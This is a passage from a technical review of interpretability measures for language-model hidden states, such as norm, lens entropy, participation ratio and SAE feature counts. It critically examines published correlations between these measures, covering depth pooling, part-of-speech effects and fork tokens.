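$$\lVert h-b\rVert^2=\sum_i z_i^2+\sum_{i\neq j}z_i z_j\,(d_i\cdot d_j)$$

When the active directions are perpendicular, the last sum is zero and the squared length equals the sum of squared activations, which Zhang and colleagues call feature energy. They state this relation for h itself, and their proof omits the offset. The omission can matter because, with an offset of (2, 2, 2, 2), B would have no active features and zero energy, while the shorter state A would have an energy of 4.

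Zhang and colleagues checked the other assumptions on SAEs for Qwen3-4B and Llama3-8B, averaging over the last quarter of the layers. The average reconstruction error was 8.7%. If the length is off by that much, the squared length is off by up to about 18%.

The average overlap between different feature directions was 0.0173. Whether this is small enough to ignore depends on how many features are active and on the signs of their overlaps. If 64 features have equal activations and every pair overlaps by +0.0173, the cross terms add 63 × 0.0173, or 109%, to the energy. With random signs, the cross terms mostly cancel, and the typical error is about 2%. Assuming random signs may be too optimistic, because Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that an SAE with too few active features mixes concepts that occur together, which gives their directions positive overlaps.

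Lee, Davies and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating and Designing Sparse Autoencoders by Approximating Quasi-Orthogonality*, derived a worst-case limit. For M features whose largest absolute overlap is ε, and with no offset,

$$\frac{\lVert h\rVert^2}{1+\varepsilon(M-1)}\le\sum_i z_i^2\le\frac{\lVert h\rVert^2}{1-\varepsilon(M-1)}$$

The upper limit exists only if ε is below 1/(M − 1). For the GPT-2 Small SAE they describe, which has 12,288 features in 768 coordinates, that threshold is 0.00008. The Welch bound, a standard geometric result, shows that the largest overlap between that many directions in that space must be at least 0.035. The theorem therefore gives no useful guarantee here, although the typical error can still be small because only a few features are active at once.

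### Why the norm doesn't determine the feature count

Suppose the relation holds exactly and the offset is zero. Activations can't be negative, so with k active features

$$\lVert h\rVert\le\sum_i z_i\le\sqrt{k}\,\lVert h\rVert$$

Total activation is at least the norm, because squaring the sum gives the energy, which is the squared norm, plus products that are all zero or positive. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, it is at most the norm times the square root of the number of active features, and it reaches this limit when all active features are equally strong. With 64 active features, total activation is between one and eight times the norm.

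The count itself has no such limits. These three sets of activations all belong to states of length 10:

| Activations | Sum of squares | Total activation | Feature count |
|---|---|---|---|
| One feature at 10 | 100 | 10 | 1 |
| Four features at 5 | 100 | 20 | 4 |
| One hundred features at 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

If every activation were either 0 or 1, the squared norm would equal the number of active features, as Lee and colleagues note in a corollary. Real activations vary in strength, so a state with a larger norm may have more active features, stronger ones, or fewer that are much stronger.

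Lee and colleagues also designed an SAE that adds features for each state until the length of the activation vector approximately matches the state's norm. A correlation between norm and count in that SAE would partly reflect this stopping rule.

The main theorem of Zhang and colleagues doesn't follow from the energy relation alone. It compares answers written with and without explicit reasoning, and assumes that reasoning adds a component nearly perpendicular to the rest of the state. The measured cosine between the two parts was 0.057. At the lengths they report, 117 for the reasoning part and 186 for the rest, the overlap term equals about 18% of the reasoning part's squared length. The theorem also concerns the length of an answer's average state, which can differ greatly from the average length of its states. For example, two perpendicular states of length 1 average to a vector of length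 0.71. The theorem therefore doesn't show that a longer state at one token has more reasoning activity than a shorter state at another.

### The two invented states under every measure

A = (3, 1, 1, 1) and B = (2, 2, 2, 2) have scores on all five measures. The last column uses the usual convention for each measure, where a lower entropy, participation ratio or count means sharper, as does a larger norm.

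| Measure | A | B | Sharper state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lens entropy, identity unembedding | 1.23 | 1.39 | A |
| Lens entropy, Hadamard unembedding | 1.23 | 0.92 | B |
| Norm | 3.46 | 4 | B |
| Coordinate participation ratio | 1.71 | 4 | A |
| Coordinate participation ratio after a Hadamard rotation | 1.71 | 1 | B |
| Feature count, four axes as features | 4 | 4 | Tie |
| Feature count, with (½, ½, ½, ½) added | 2 | 1 | B |
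| Cosine change between A and B | 0.134 | 0.134 | Neither |
| Window participation ratio of A and B | 1.14 | 1.14 | Neither |

Replacing the identity unembedding with the Hadamard matrix reverses how lens entropy ranks the hidden states by sharpness, but does not change their norms or coordinate participation ratios. Lens entropy therefore gives the same ranking as the participation ratio under one unembedding and the same ranking as the norm under the other.

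Rotating both states and the identity unembedding together, by contrast, leaves the logits, predictions and lens entropies unchanged. A is still sharper by entropy, but B is now sharper by coordinate participation ratio, although the two measures agreed before the rotation. Any agreement between them in a real model therefore depends on the axes that training produced.

### Which correlations would be findings

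| Pair | What the formulas imply | Use as independent evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine change and participation ratio of two states of length 1 | Identical order while cosines are positive | None |
| Cosine change and rank of a longer window | Can disagree, but share some pairs of states | Limited |
| Norm and sum of squared activations | Nearly equal if the SAE's assumptions hold | Tests the SAE only |
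| Norm and lens entropy without final normalisation | Negative when direction is fixed | Weak |
| Norm and feature count | Either sign, but thresholds favour a positive one | Limited unless the SAE rescales its input |
| Norm and coordinate participation ratio | Either sign, but outliers favour a negative one | Good after removal of outlier coordinates |
| Normalised lens entropy and norm | Either sign | Good |
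| Normalised lens entropy and coordinate participation ratio, feature count or cosine change | Either sign | Good |

Lens entropy is the most useful measure to pair with the others because it is the only one that depends on the unembedding. It can rise or fall as the norm grows, since added length in directions that the unembedding maps to zero flattens the distribution.

A few tokens with massive activations could make three of the measures correlate across a whole text, even when their formulas don't require it. A massive activation raises the norm, lowers the coordinate participation ratio and, if the previous state lacks it, raises cosine change. A researcher should therefore recompute the correlations without the outlier coordinates and the first position.

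Randomly rotating the hidden states is another check on the coordinate participation ratio. Rotation brings most states' ratios close to that of a random direction and removes the differences between tokens that depend on the original axes. If the correlation with lens entropy disappears after rotation, it depended on those axes, and a researcher would need to explain why they matter.

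## Measured correlations between the measures

Zhang and colleagues came closest to comparing these measures directly. They computed the norm, several kinds of entropy and the activation strength of selected sparse-autoencoder (SAE) features for states from the same models, then calculated rank correlations between the measures. They also shrank the states with the largest norms to see how the models' answers changed.

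### Choosing the reasoning features

The main experiments used five Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters and two Llama models fine-tuned on reasoning text from DeepSeek-R1. For each layer, Zhang and colleagues trained a separate SAE on hidden states recorded while the model answered questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. The model answered each question twice, once with its reasoning written out and once directly. They then compared the average activation of every feature i in the two kinds of answer:

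$$\Delta z_i=\bar z_i^{\,\text{reasoning}}-\bar z_i^{\,\text{direct}}$$

The features with the largest differences in each layer became that layer's "reasoning features", and the plots use the top five.

These features capture the contrast between the two kinds of answer well. In the later layers of Qwen3-4B and Llama3-8B, the top five features combined gave a direction with a cosine of 0.87 to the difference between the average states, and 668 features gave 0.95. But the answers differ in wording as well as reasoning, so a feature for "wait" or an equals sign could rank near the top even if it played no part in finding the answer.

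### Correlations with feature strength and output entropy

The comparison covers four statistics, each computed at every layer. The first is the norm of the hidden state. Layer hidden entropy is the entropy of a softmax over the state's coordinates. Layer output entropy is the entropy after the unembedding and softmax, which is the same as lens entropy except that the published formula omits the final normalisation. Attention entropy measures how widely a position spreads its attention over the positions it can attend to, averaged over the layer's attention heads.

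| Statistic | Correlated with | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B | Llama3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norm | Feature strength | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.84 |
| Norm | Output entropy | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| Layer hidden entropy | Feature strength | −0.42 | −0.20 | −0.47 | −0.70 |
| Layer hidden entropy | Output entropy | −0.09 | −0.14 | −0.16 | −0.32 |
| Layer output entropy | Feature strength | −0.62 | −0.65 | −0.70 | −0.72 |
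| Layer output entropy | Output entropy | −0.23 | −0.32 | −0.28 | −0.35 |
| Attention entropy | Feature strength | −0.51 | −0.54 | −0.53 | 0.02 |
| Attention entropy | Output entropy | 0.28 | 0.32 | 0.23 | 0.37 |

The correlations with feature strength use all layers, and those with output entropy use only the last quarter of them. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the norm tracks reasoning more closely than the other statistics. They count high output entropy as a sign of reasoning because it often occurs where several continuations are plausible.

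The second row matters most for sharpness. Longer states went with less certain predictions, the opposite of what a longer state is usually taken to mean. This also conflicts with one of the paper's explanations, that critical tokens need widely separated logits and therefore longer states, because widely separated logits would give low entropy. The paper's other explanation, that training puts more pressure on difficult tokens, fits the result better. The entropy neurons found in GPT-2 also fit it better, since they can lengthen the last state and flatten the prediction, but a correlation can't show that such neurons are responsible.

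The first row is about the strength of a few selected features, not how many features there are. Some agreement between norm and strength follows from the algebra.

If the code also omits normalisation, a larger norm alone tends to lower both entropies computed from the hidden state. Their negative correlations with feature strength may then partly reflect the norm's positive correlation with it.

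The missing normalisation could also explain why layer output entropy correlates negatively with output entropy, even though the two would be identical at the last layer if both included the final normalisation. If longer states have higher output entropy but, without the normalisation, lower layer output entropy, the two will tend to move in opposite directions.

### How depth can produce a correlation

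In the Qwen3 models, both the norm and the strength of the reasoning features rise steeply in about the last quarter of the layers. Values pooled over layers can then correlate even if the two quantities are unrelated among the tokens of any single layer. Suppose four tokens have these values in two layers:

| Layer | Norms | Activations | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 2, 4, 1, 3 | 0 |
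| Later | 11, 12, 13, 14 | 12, 14, 11, 13 | 0 |
| Both pooled | All eight | All eight | 0.76 |

Each value in the later layer is the matching value in the earlier layer plus 10. Within either layer, a token's norm doesn't help predict its activation, yet the correlation is high when the two layers are pooled. With many tokens and ten layers whose values don't overlap, the pooled correlation would reach 0.99.

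The pattern in the Qwen3 models is closer to a single step, with low values for the first three quarters of the depth and high values after that. If norm and activation were unrelated on each side of the step, the step alone would give a rank correlation of about 0.56, and any gradual rise before or after it would add to that. Only correlations within single layers could show how much of the published 0.84 to 0.88 reflects differences between tokens.

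Zhang and colleagues also varied the SAE's size, training time and sparsity penalty, and reported that the late rise in norm remained. As described, this check couldn't have failed, because the norm of a hidden state doesn't depend on the SAE.

This problem affects the correlation between norm and output entropy less, because a token has the same output entropy whichever layer its norm comes from. If every layer contributes the same tokens, pooling can't create a correlation with output entropy from depth alone, and it usually weakens one that exists. For example, the last quarter of a 36-layer model has nine layers. If the ranges of their norms didn't overlap, the pooled rank correlation couldn't exceed about 1/9, or 0.11, even if the two measures agreed perfectly within each layer.

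The published values of 0.52 to 0.67 are well above that, so either the norms of these layers overlap a lot or the researchers combined the layers in some other way. The appendix that defines the statistics doesn't state how many tokens the correlations include, or whether each correlated value is for a single token or is an average. The values can't be averages over all tokens, because output entropy would then be a single number, and a correlation needs more than one.

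Differences between kinds of text could still contribute to the correlation between norm and entropy. At layer 34 of Qwen3-8B, hidden states had larger norms throughout when the model wrote out its reasoning than when it answered directly, and the gap was larger at later tokens. If the data mix both kinds of answer, and written reasoning also has higher output entropy, norm and entropy will correlate even if they are unrelated within each kind. Position in the text could have the same effect.

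### Shrinking the longest states

Zhang and colleagues tested whether long states matter for reasoning by shrinking them in the last quarter of the layers. They multiplied a state by 0.1 whenever its norm exceeded a threshold adapted to the layer. As a control, they shrank an equal proportion of states chosen at random. The table gives accuracy in per cent on GSM8K and on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

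| Model and benchmark | Unchanged | 0.5%, longest | 0.5%, random | 5%, longest | 5%, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, GSM8K | 90.0 | 48.7 | 88.3 | 0.2 | 45.6 |
| Qwen3-14B, GSM8K | 96.1 | 92.3 | 95.1 | 33.6 | 61.3 |
| Qwen3-14B, GPQA | 58.8 | 28.8 | 53.3 | 0.0 | 5.6 |
| Llama-8B, GSM8K | 88.3 | 87.7 | 88.1 | 80.1 | 85.9 |
| Llama-8B, GPQA | 50.5 | 50.3 | 52.2 | 37.6 | 44.0 |

Shrinking the longest states did more damage in every row, although the difference was small for Llama at the lower rate. In one example, a model still found the right answer to a word problem after random suppression at 271 of 2,048 tokens, though much of its text was garbled. Suppressing long states at 91 tokens reduced the answer to fragments.

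Because the next block normalises its input, shrinking a state tenfold doesn't change that block's output. The output is then ten times as large relative to the state it is added to, so the state loses much of what earlier layers contributed.

The random control differs from the targeted version in the length of the states it shrinks, and probably also in how often it shrinks the same token's state. A token with a long state in one layer probably has a long state in the next, so the targeted version may shrink that token's state repeatedly. Random suppression chooses tokens independently in each layer. At a rate of 0.5% over nine layers, it affects about 4.4% of tokens, nearly all of them once, while the targeted version could affect 0.5% of tokens nine times each. A closer control would pick random tokens and shrink their states in as many successive layers as the targeted version does.

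Massive activations are another possible cause. A late block normally cancels these extreme values, so shrinking the state before that block would leave a large remainder, whether or not the token has anything to do with reasoning. The experiment is therefore good evidence that long states matter to the output, but weaker evidence that their length measures reasoning.

### Using the norm to trigger extra computation

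In a second set of experiments, Zhang and colleagues used the norm in three methods. The first two detected peaks in the norm during generation, using the rule based on quartiles. At a peak, one ran the state through the same layer again, and the other found the most similar earlier state with a high norm in the answer and added it to the current state. The third method generated several answers and chose one based on their norms.

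For the method that adds an earlier state, they also tried triggers based on other measures, which gives an indirect comparison. On the 2024 AIME competition problems, accuracy in per cent was as follows:

| Trigger | Qwen3-4B | Llama-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60.0 | 40.0 |
| Norm | 66.7 | 51.7 |
| SAE features | 65.0 | 53.3 |
| Entropy | 56.7 | 40.0 |
| Probability of the token | 56.7 | 43.3 |

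Norm and SAE features gave similar gains, while entropy gave none. This suggests entropy picks out different tokens from the norm, or tokens where this intervention helps less. But AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 percentage points. On GSM8K, which has over a thousand problems, Qwen3-4B scored 96.7% with the norm and 96.4% with entropy.

Running the layer again at hidden states with large norms raised Qwen3-4B's score on AIME 2024 from 60% to 70%, but lowered its score on NQ-Open, a benchmark of factual questions, from 28.8% to 25.2%. With a fixed norm threshold instead of one that adapts to the text, the AIME score fell to 23.3%, evidently because what counts as a peak norm varies between texts.

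In Qwen3-8B, the average total norm was two to three times as high for answers to AIME and GPQA questions as for answers to grade-school mathematics problems. This mostly reflects longer answers, since the total is a sum over tokens. Mathematical answers had fewer peaks per token, but the peaks were higher. The total norm and the height of its peaks can therefore rank tasks differently, even though both come from the same measure.

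### Which tokens stand out

Zhang and colleagues made word clouds of the tokens whose hidden states had large norms and of those with strong reasoning features. At layer 20 of Qwen3-8B, the reasoning features were strongest at mathematical terms such as "polynomial" and "vector" and at words such as "compute" and "check", while the norm tended to be large at words such as "can", "might" and "still". At layer 30, both clouds contained many connectives, including "if", "so", "but" and "not". In the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, the norm cloud still consisted largely of symbols and mathematical notation at layer 75, and connectives became prominent only near layer 79.

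The two clouds at layer 30 look alike, but the method favours common words. Each word's size depends on its total score, so a word that occurs 100 times with a norm of 20 would appear larger than one that occurs five times with a norm of 100. Dividing by the number of occurrences would remove this advantage. A word cloud also can't show whether both measures pick the same occurrences of "so".

Zhang and colleagues compared plots of the norm over the course of an answer with mutual information, an estimate of how much a hidden state reveals about the correct answer. They report that the main peaks line up. Some peaks in the norm fell at tokens that made the correct answer less predictable, which they interpret as the model trying out ideas.

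Yauw, Kou and Yang (2026), in *Integrated and Cross-Architecture Interpretation of LLM Reasoning*, counted such coincidences for settling depth instead of the norm, testing whether mutual-information peaks occur at tokens whose predictions settle late. They used three reasoning models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 and 200 problems each in mathematics, programming, logic and common sense. To estimate mutual information, they compared each last-layer state with a vector for the correct answer. They identified late-settling tokens with the rule behind the deep-thinking ratio, except that the lens distribution had to stay close to the final one once it got close.

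Between 63% and 94% of the peaks were late-settling tokens, with an average of 82% over ten combinations of model and subject. Yauw and colleagues conclude that tokens that are informative about the answer form a small subset of those that need deep computation. However, late-settling tokens made up 46% to 76% of all tokens, so a random choice of tokens would already have produced a large overlap:

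| Late-settling share of all tokens | Expected overlap by chance | Observed overlap relative to chance, if 82% |
|---|---|---|
| 46% | 46% | 1.8 times |
| 60% | 60% | 1.4 times |
| 76% | 76% | 1.1 times |

Llama-8B had the lowest overlap on programming problems, and that overlap might not exceed chance. Yauw and colleagues note that Llama's overlap on logic and common-sense problems was above chance, but their significance tests compare the models with each other, not each overlap with chance.

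The peaks also vary between repeated answers and with the method's settings. When the models answered the same mathematics problems three times, only 9% to 28% of the tokens that were peaks in any answer were peaks in all three. Some of this variation comes from differences in the generated text. The method's width setting determines how close two vectors must be to count as similar. Raising it from 10 to 200 increased the share of mathematics problems with at least one peak from 52% to 94% in the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model.

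Peaks often fell on words such as "So", "Wait" and "First", while late-settling tokens were mostly spaces, punctuation and words such as "the". Settling late is far too common to identify the peaks. Peaks made up only 1% to 3% of tokens, so most late-settling tokens weren't peaks.

### Averages over four small models

Adeseye, Adeseye and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy and Attention Dynamics in Small Language Models*, compared entropy, norm and movement in four models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters. The models answered 790 questions from TruthfulQA and always chose the top-ranked token. The last column divides the average movement by the average norm:

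| Model | Output entropy (nats) | Norm | Movement | Movement relative to norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.57 | 13.1 | 9.7 | 0.74 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 0.68 | 6,419.7 | 1,600.6 | 0.25 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 0.12 | 137.4 | 67.8 | 0.49 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.37 | 567.0 | 303.2 | 0.53 |

Adeseye and colleagues conclude that larger movements go with more uncertainty, since Gemma has the highest entropy and the most movement. They also describe DeepSeek as having the least movement, but Llama has less in their own figures. Across the four models, the rank correlation between entropy and movement is 0.4. Nine of the 24 orderings of four models would give a correlation at least that high. The ordinary correlation is 0.64, but it falls to −0.12 without Gemma.

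Much of the difference in movement between the models comes from scale. Gemma's states are almost 500 times as long as Llama's, so even a small change in direction moves them a large distance. When movement is divided by the norm, Gemma moves the least of the four models, and the rank correlation between movement and entropy changes from 0.4 to −0.2. Euclidean change is sensitive to this difference in scale, unlike cosine change.

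The main text presents movement as the change between consecutive tokens, but the appendix defines it as the distance between consecutive layers at one token. The appendix definition is more likely, because the conclusion lists movement across tokens as future work.

Even with a clear definition and comparable units, each model's averages couldn't show how entropy and movement relate from token to token. Suppose one model has three tokens with entropies of 1, 2 and 3 and movements of 3, 2 and 1, while another has entropies of 4, 5 and 6 and movements of 6, 5 and 4. The second model has higher averages on both measures, but within each model, the token with the highest entropy has the least movement.

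The averages also cover answers of very different lengths, with a mean of 26 tokens for DeepSeek and 431 for Qwen. Entropy fell from the first fifth of an answer to the last in Llama and DeepSeek but rose in Gemma and Qwen, so a single average depends partly on how much of each answer lies near its beginning or end.

### Pairs that remain uncompared

The five measures form ten pairs. In these three studies, norm and output entropy are the only pair with a correlation that may describe individual tokens. None of the three reports a per-token correlation for the other nine:

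| First measure | Second measure |
|---|---|
| Entropy | Participation ratio or window rank, feature count, cosine change |
| Norm | Participation ratio or window rank, feature count, cosine change |
| Participation ratio or window rank | Feature count, cosine change |
| Feature count | Cosine change |

### A comparison of individual tokens

A sound comparison would compute all the measures from the same hidden states. Cosine change needs two states, and the later one should be the state that the other measures use. The comparison should also treat the first position and the outlier coordinates the same way for every measure.

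The researcher should then calculate a separate correlation for each layer. This removes the depth effect but leaves dozens of results to choose from. With 36 layers and ten pairs of measures, there are 360 correlations, and about 18 would pass the usual 5% significance test by chance even if no pair were related. Choosing the layer on one set of texts and testing its correlation on another would avoid this problem.

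Properties of the tokens can produce a correlation within a layer too. A partial correlation estimates what remains after accounting for such a property, here called z. For rank correlations r between measures x and y, it is

$$r_{xy\cdot z}=\frac{r_{xy}-r_{xz}\,r_{yz}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{xz}^2)(1-r_{yz}^2)}}$$

If two measures correlate at 0.5 with each other and each correlates at 0.7 with token position, their partial correlation controlling for position is only 0.02. Position would then account for nearly all of their apparent agreement.

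Token identity has no natural order, so controlling for it requires a different method. The researcher can rank all tokens on each measure, subtract from each rank the average for all occurrences of the same token, and correlate the remainders. This compares each "of" only with other occurrences of "of". The method needs several occurrences of each token, so rare words contribute little. It also controls for the frequency of the input token, which is the same at every occurrence, but the frequency of the token generated next would need its own control.

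Neighbouring positions share much of their context, so 10,000 tokens provide less evidence than 10,000 independent observations. If each measure's correlation between one position and the next is a and b, and the correlation fades geometrically with distance, the effective number of observations for testing whether the measures are related is approximately

$$n_{\mathrm{eff}}=n\,\frac{1-ab}{1+ab}$$

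With a = b = 0.9, the 10,000 tokens are equivalent to about 1,050 independent tokens, and the standard error of a correlation near zero rises from 0.01 to 0.03. Block resampling accounts for this without assuming a particular pattern of dependence between tokens. It draws whole answers, or long stretches of them, at random with replacement, recalculates the correlation each time, and uses the spread of the results as the margin of error. Drawing whole answers is safer when all the tokens in an answer share a topic or style.

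A correlation over all tokens may not show whether two measures rank the same tokens as sharpest. A more direct test is to take the sharpest tenth of tokens by each measure and count how many are in both groups. With 1,000 tokens, each group has 100, and unrelated measures would share 10 on average. If the tokens were independent, a count between about 5 and 16 would be compatible with chance. Dependence between neighbouring tokens widens that range, so the researcher should use block resampling here as well.

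For comparison, two measures with bell-shaped distributions and a correlation of 0.5 would share about 32 of their 100 sharpest tokens. That is more than three times the overlap expected by chance, but still less than a third of the tokens. It isn't settled whether a long state counts as sharp or flat, so the researcher should compare the tenth of tokens with the lowest entropy against both the tokens with the longest states and those with the shortest.

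## Content words, function words and punctuation under each measure

Content words include nouns, verbs and adjectives, while function words include determiners ("the"), prepositions and conjunctions. Settling depth is the measure with the most evidence by word type, and its results suggest that states are sharper at function words and punctuation than at content words. If function words and punctuation count as filler, the hypothesis predicts the opposite.

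### Settling depth by part of speech

Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, gave four models the beginnings of Wikipedia passages and sorted the predicted next words by part of speech, using 100,000 beginnings for each model and part of speech. They used the tuned lens to find the first layer at which the model's eventual prediction ranked first. In Pythia-6.9B and Llama3-8B, which both have 32 layers, determiners reached the top rank at around layer 5 on average, and nouns, verbs and adjectives at around layer 20. Prepositions and punctuation also reached it early. The order was the same when the researchers instead recorded the layer from which the word stayed on top. By this measure, predictions of filler settle earlier than predictions of content words, which is the reverse of "flat at filler".

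However, a default guess can make frequent words appear to settle early. Suppose the first 20 layers contain no information about the context, so the lens predicts "the" at every position, and from layer 21 it predicts the correct word. Every position where the model finally predicts "the" would then settle at layer 1, while every position before a noun would settle at layer 21.

Real early layers partly behave like this. At the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, more than 75% of the top-ranked tokens were among the ten most frequent in the corpus, compared with about a third of the final predictions. Later layers changed about 80% of these early predictions, so an early "the" is weak evidence that the final prediction will be "the". A fairer statistic would be the share of early predictions of each word type that remain unchanged at the final layer.

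Gupta and colleagues checked whether training the tuned lens caused the preference for frequent tokens. They trained a lens in which "the" counted a thousandth as much as usual, and "the" was still the second most common top prediction in early layers. But with the plain logit lens, tokens outside the thousand most frequent dominated those layers. The layer at which determiners first become the top prediction may therefore depend heavily on the lens.

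Rathi (2026) found a similar order using the plain logit lens in *LayerLens*, a master's project. The main model was Qwen3-0.6B, which has 28 layers, and the corpus contained 2,500 sentences from news, biomedical papers, children's stories, tweets and computer code. Rathi tracked the rank of the word that came next in the text, whether or not the model predicted it. The saturation layer was the first layer from which this rank stayed the same for five layers.

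| Part of speech | Average saturation layer |
|---|---|
| Conjunction | 22 |
| Determiner, preposition | 25 |
| Auxiliary verb, noun, verb | 27 |
| Proper noun | 28 |

The order was similar in all four kinds of natural-language text, with rank correlations between 0.74 and 0.98. The pattern across layers was also similar in GPT-2.

Rathi's measure depends strongly on how predictable a word is. A word that the model ranks first can easily keep that exact rank for five layers, but a word ranked around 5,000th usually moves a little at each layer. Words that never stabilised received the last layer as their default score. If the recorded layer is the first of the five, no word can stabilise later than layer 24, so the average of 27.9 for proper nouns means that more than nine in ten received the default. 81% of verbs never ranked first at any layer, compared with 33% of determiners. Rathi also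 left out words that saturated before layer 10, which may have removed some of the earliest function words and narrowed the gap between function words and content words.

*The Truncation Blind Spot* (2026) also found that content words are harder to predict than function words. It tested three sizes of GPT-2 on 600 pairs of prompts and reference continuations. Tokens from content words fell outside the model's top ten candidates 42.4% of the time, compared with 12.0% for tokens from function words. To test whether word type affects depth apart from predictability, a researcher would have to compare content and function words with the same final probability.

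Most of the late-settling tokens that Yauw and colleagues counted were spaces, punctuation and words such as "the". This need not contradict the two studies above, because very frequent tokens can make up most of such a list even if only a small share of their occurrences settle late.

### Context stored at function words and punctuation

Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Microscope*, a different work from the similarly titled one by Liu and colleagues, measured how much of the preceding text a researcher can recover from the hidden states at a single token. Their method takes the token's states at all layers, combines them with learned weights and passes the result through a small network to produce one vector, e. A trainable copy of the language model then tries to reconstruct the preceding text from this vector. The score for token i is the reconstruction loss

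$$C_i=-\log P(w_1,\ldots,w_{i-1}\mid e_i)$$

so a lower value means that the states contain more recoverable context. The researchers trained the system on simple stories, textbooks and code, and scored tokens in Wikipedia articles.

In models from the OPT, Phi and Llama families, determiners and punctuation had the lowest losses and nouns had among the highest. Razzhigaev and colleagues suggest that models use determiners and punctuation, which seem minor, to collect context. Part of the difference may come from grammar, because the word before "the" is often a preposition or a verb, while the word before a noun could be any of thousands of adjectives. Measuring the loss separately for nearby and distant words would show how much grammar contributes.

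*The Changing Geometry of Grammar* (2026) offers related evidence from two encoder models, ModernBERT and a version of BigBird. A classifier predicted the medical specialty of an abstract from the average state of either its content words or its function words. Accuracy rose at around layer 19, much more steeply for function words, until it was nearly equal for the two groups. However, the state of a function word in an encoder can also draw on later words, which a causal mask prevents during generation.

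Razzhigaev and colleagues tested whether these tokens matter by deleting them from the prompts of two benchmarks, MMLU and BABILong. BABILong prompts contain a few relevant facts among up to 4,000 tokens of other text. The table gives the loss of accuracy in percentage points across four models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. Stopwords are common words such as "the", "and" and "in".

| Deleted tokens | Loss on MMLU | Loss on BABILong |
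|---|---|---|
| Stopwords | 3.0 to 6.5 | 4.0 to 8.6 |
| Punctuation | 0.7 to 1.4 | 2.9 to 5.1 |
| Articles | 0.6 to 1.5 | −0.1 to 3.4 |
| Stopwords and punctuation | 4.0 to 7.9 | 4.4 to 9.8 |
| Only those that GPT-4o considered safe to delete | 1.6 to 3.1 | 2.8 to 6.1 |

Deleting a word removes its hidden states, but it also removes the word's meaning and makes the text ungrammatical. Words such as "from" and "to" can determine the answer to a question. Having GPT-4o select the deletions reduces the loss of meaning, but the remaining text is still unlike most training data. A more direct test of the storage explanation would be to delete the same number of content words, or to keep the function words but block later positions from attending to them.

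Even if the explanation is right, a token's state can be important for storing context when the choice of that token doesn't affect the content that follows. In "The Colosseum, which is in the city of", the state at the comma may contain information about the Colosseum that later positions use, but the state at a dash in the same place could store the same information and lead to the same continuation.

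The two findings also concern different hidden states. Settling depth describes the state from which the model predicts the comma, and contextual memory describes the states it computes after reading the comma. The model can therefore settle on a comma at an early layer and then store a lot of context at the comma's position.

### Where part of speech fails

Function words include connectives such as "but", "if" and "because", which can redirect a text. For example, "The test was positive, but" and "The test was positive, so" lead to different continuations. Word clouds of late-layer norms also featured many connectives, so grouping them with "the" and "of" could hide a difference between words that redirect the text and filler.

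*Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) found that connectives often have high output entropy. The study covered more than a million tokens that Qwen3-8B generated for problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME competitions. Just over half had an output entropy below 0.01 nats, and a fifth exceeded 0.672 nats, which is equivalent to a choice between about two equally likely candidates. Among tokens that occurred more than 100 times, those with the highest average entropy included "however", "unless", "since", "because" and "suppose". Those with the lowest included word endings and pieces of code or formulas.

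Conjunctions saturated earliest in Rathi's results, while connectives such as "since" had high entropy in Qwen3-8B. The results may differ because "and" makes up a large share of conjunctions in ordinary text and has a very different effect from "because". There are also many ways to begin the next step in mathematical reasoning.

Wang and colleagues call the high-entropy tokens forks. In one test of this label, they changed the sampling temperature separately for tokens with entropy above and below 0.672 nats. Lowering the temperature reduced accuracy much more at the high-entropy tokens than at the others, and raising it gave much better results at the high-entropy tokens. But the comparison is uneven, because where one token already has nearly all the probability, a lower temperature changes almost nothing and a higher one mostly introduces errors.

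In another experiment, they used only the fifth of tokens with the highest entropy for reinforcement learning. Accuracy on AIME 2025 was 11 percentage points higher than with training on all tokens for Qwen3-32B, 5 points higher for Qwen3-14B, and about the same for Qwen3-8B. High-entropy tokens are evidently useful for training as a group, but neither experiment shows which individual tokens change the outcome.

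Sorting tokens by part of speech also groups the later pieces of split words with content words, even though these pieces are easy to predict. Gupta and colleagues examined three-token facts, such as "New York City", that Pythia-6.9B recalled correctly. They found that the first token reached the top rank at around layer 27, the second at around layer 20 and the third at around layer 12. Once the model has generated the first token, few alternatives remain for the others.

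In mathematical text, many important tokens aren't words. *Fork-Think with Confidence* (2026) chose points in AIME solutions where it started alternative continuations. The most common tokens at these points were variables, digits and operators, such as "x", "5" and "=". On AIME 2024, 83% of the points came directly after a key reasoning step or in the middle of one.

A punctuation mark or function word can be the point where a correct and an incorrect solution diverge. *The Direction of Ignorance* (2026) describes three grade-school mathematics problems on which Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct originally chose a comma, a full stop or "The" and then left out part of the problem. Weakening a direction in the hidden states that favours frequent tokens led the model to choose "invited", "one" or "Each" instead, and it reached the correct answer. In one case, the original solution counted four friends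 but left out the birthday host. The intervention stayed in effect after the changed token, so that token may not account for the whole improvement. The paper presents the cases only as illustrations.

### Resampling the continuations

A better criterion is to replace a token, let the model continue and check whether the outcome changes. In *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) did this at every token of a generated answer, the base path. At each position, they inserted up to ten candidate tokens in turn, each with a probability of at least 5%, and sampled 30 continuations for each. A second model extracted the final answer from each continuation.

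For token w at position t, averaging the outcomes R of its continuations gives an outcome distribution. Weighting these distributions by the tokens' probabilities gives one for the position as a whole:

$$o_{t,w}=\mathbb E\big[R\mid x_{<t},\,w\big],\qquad o_t=\sum_w p_w\,o_{t,w}$$

A position is a fork if outcome distributions differ greatly between its candidate tokens, or if oₜ changes abruptly at that position along the base path. Bigelow and colleagues used a statistical model to find these changes.

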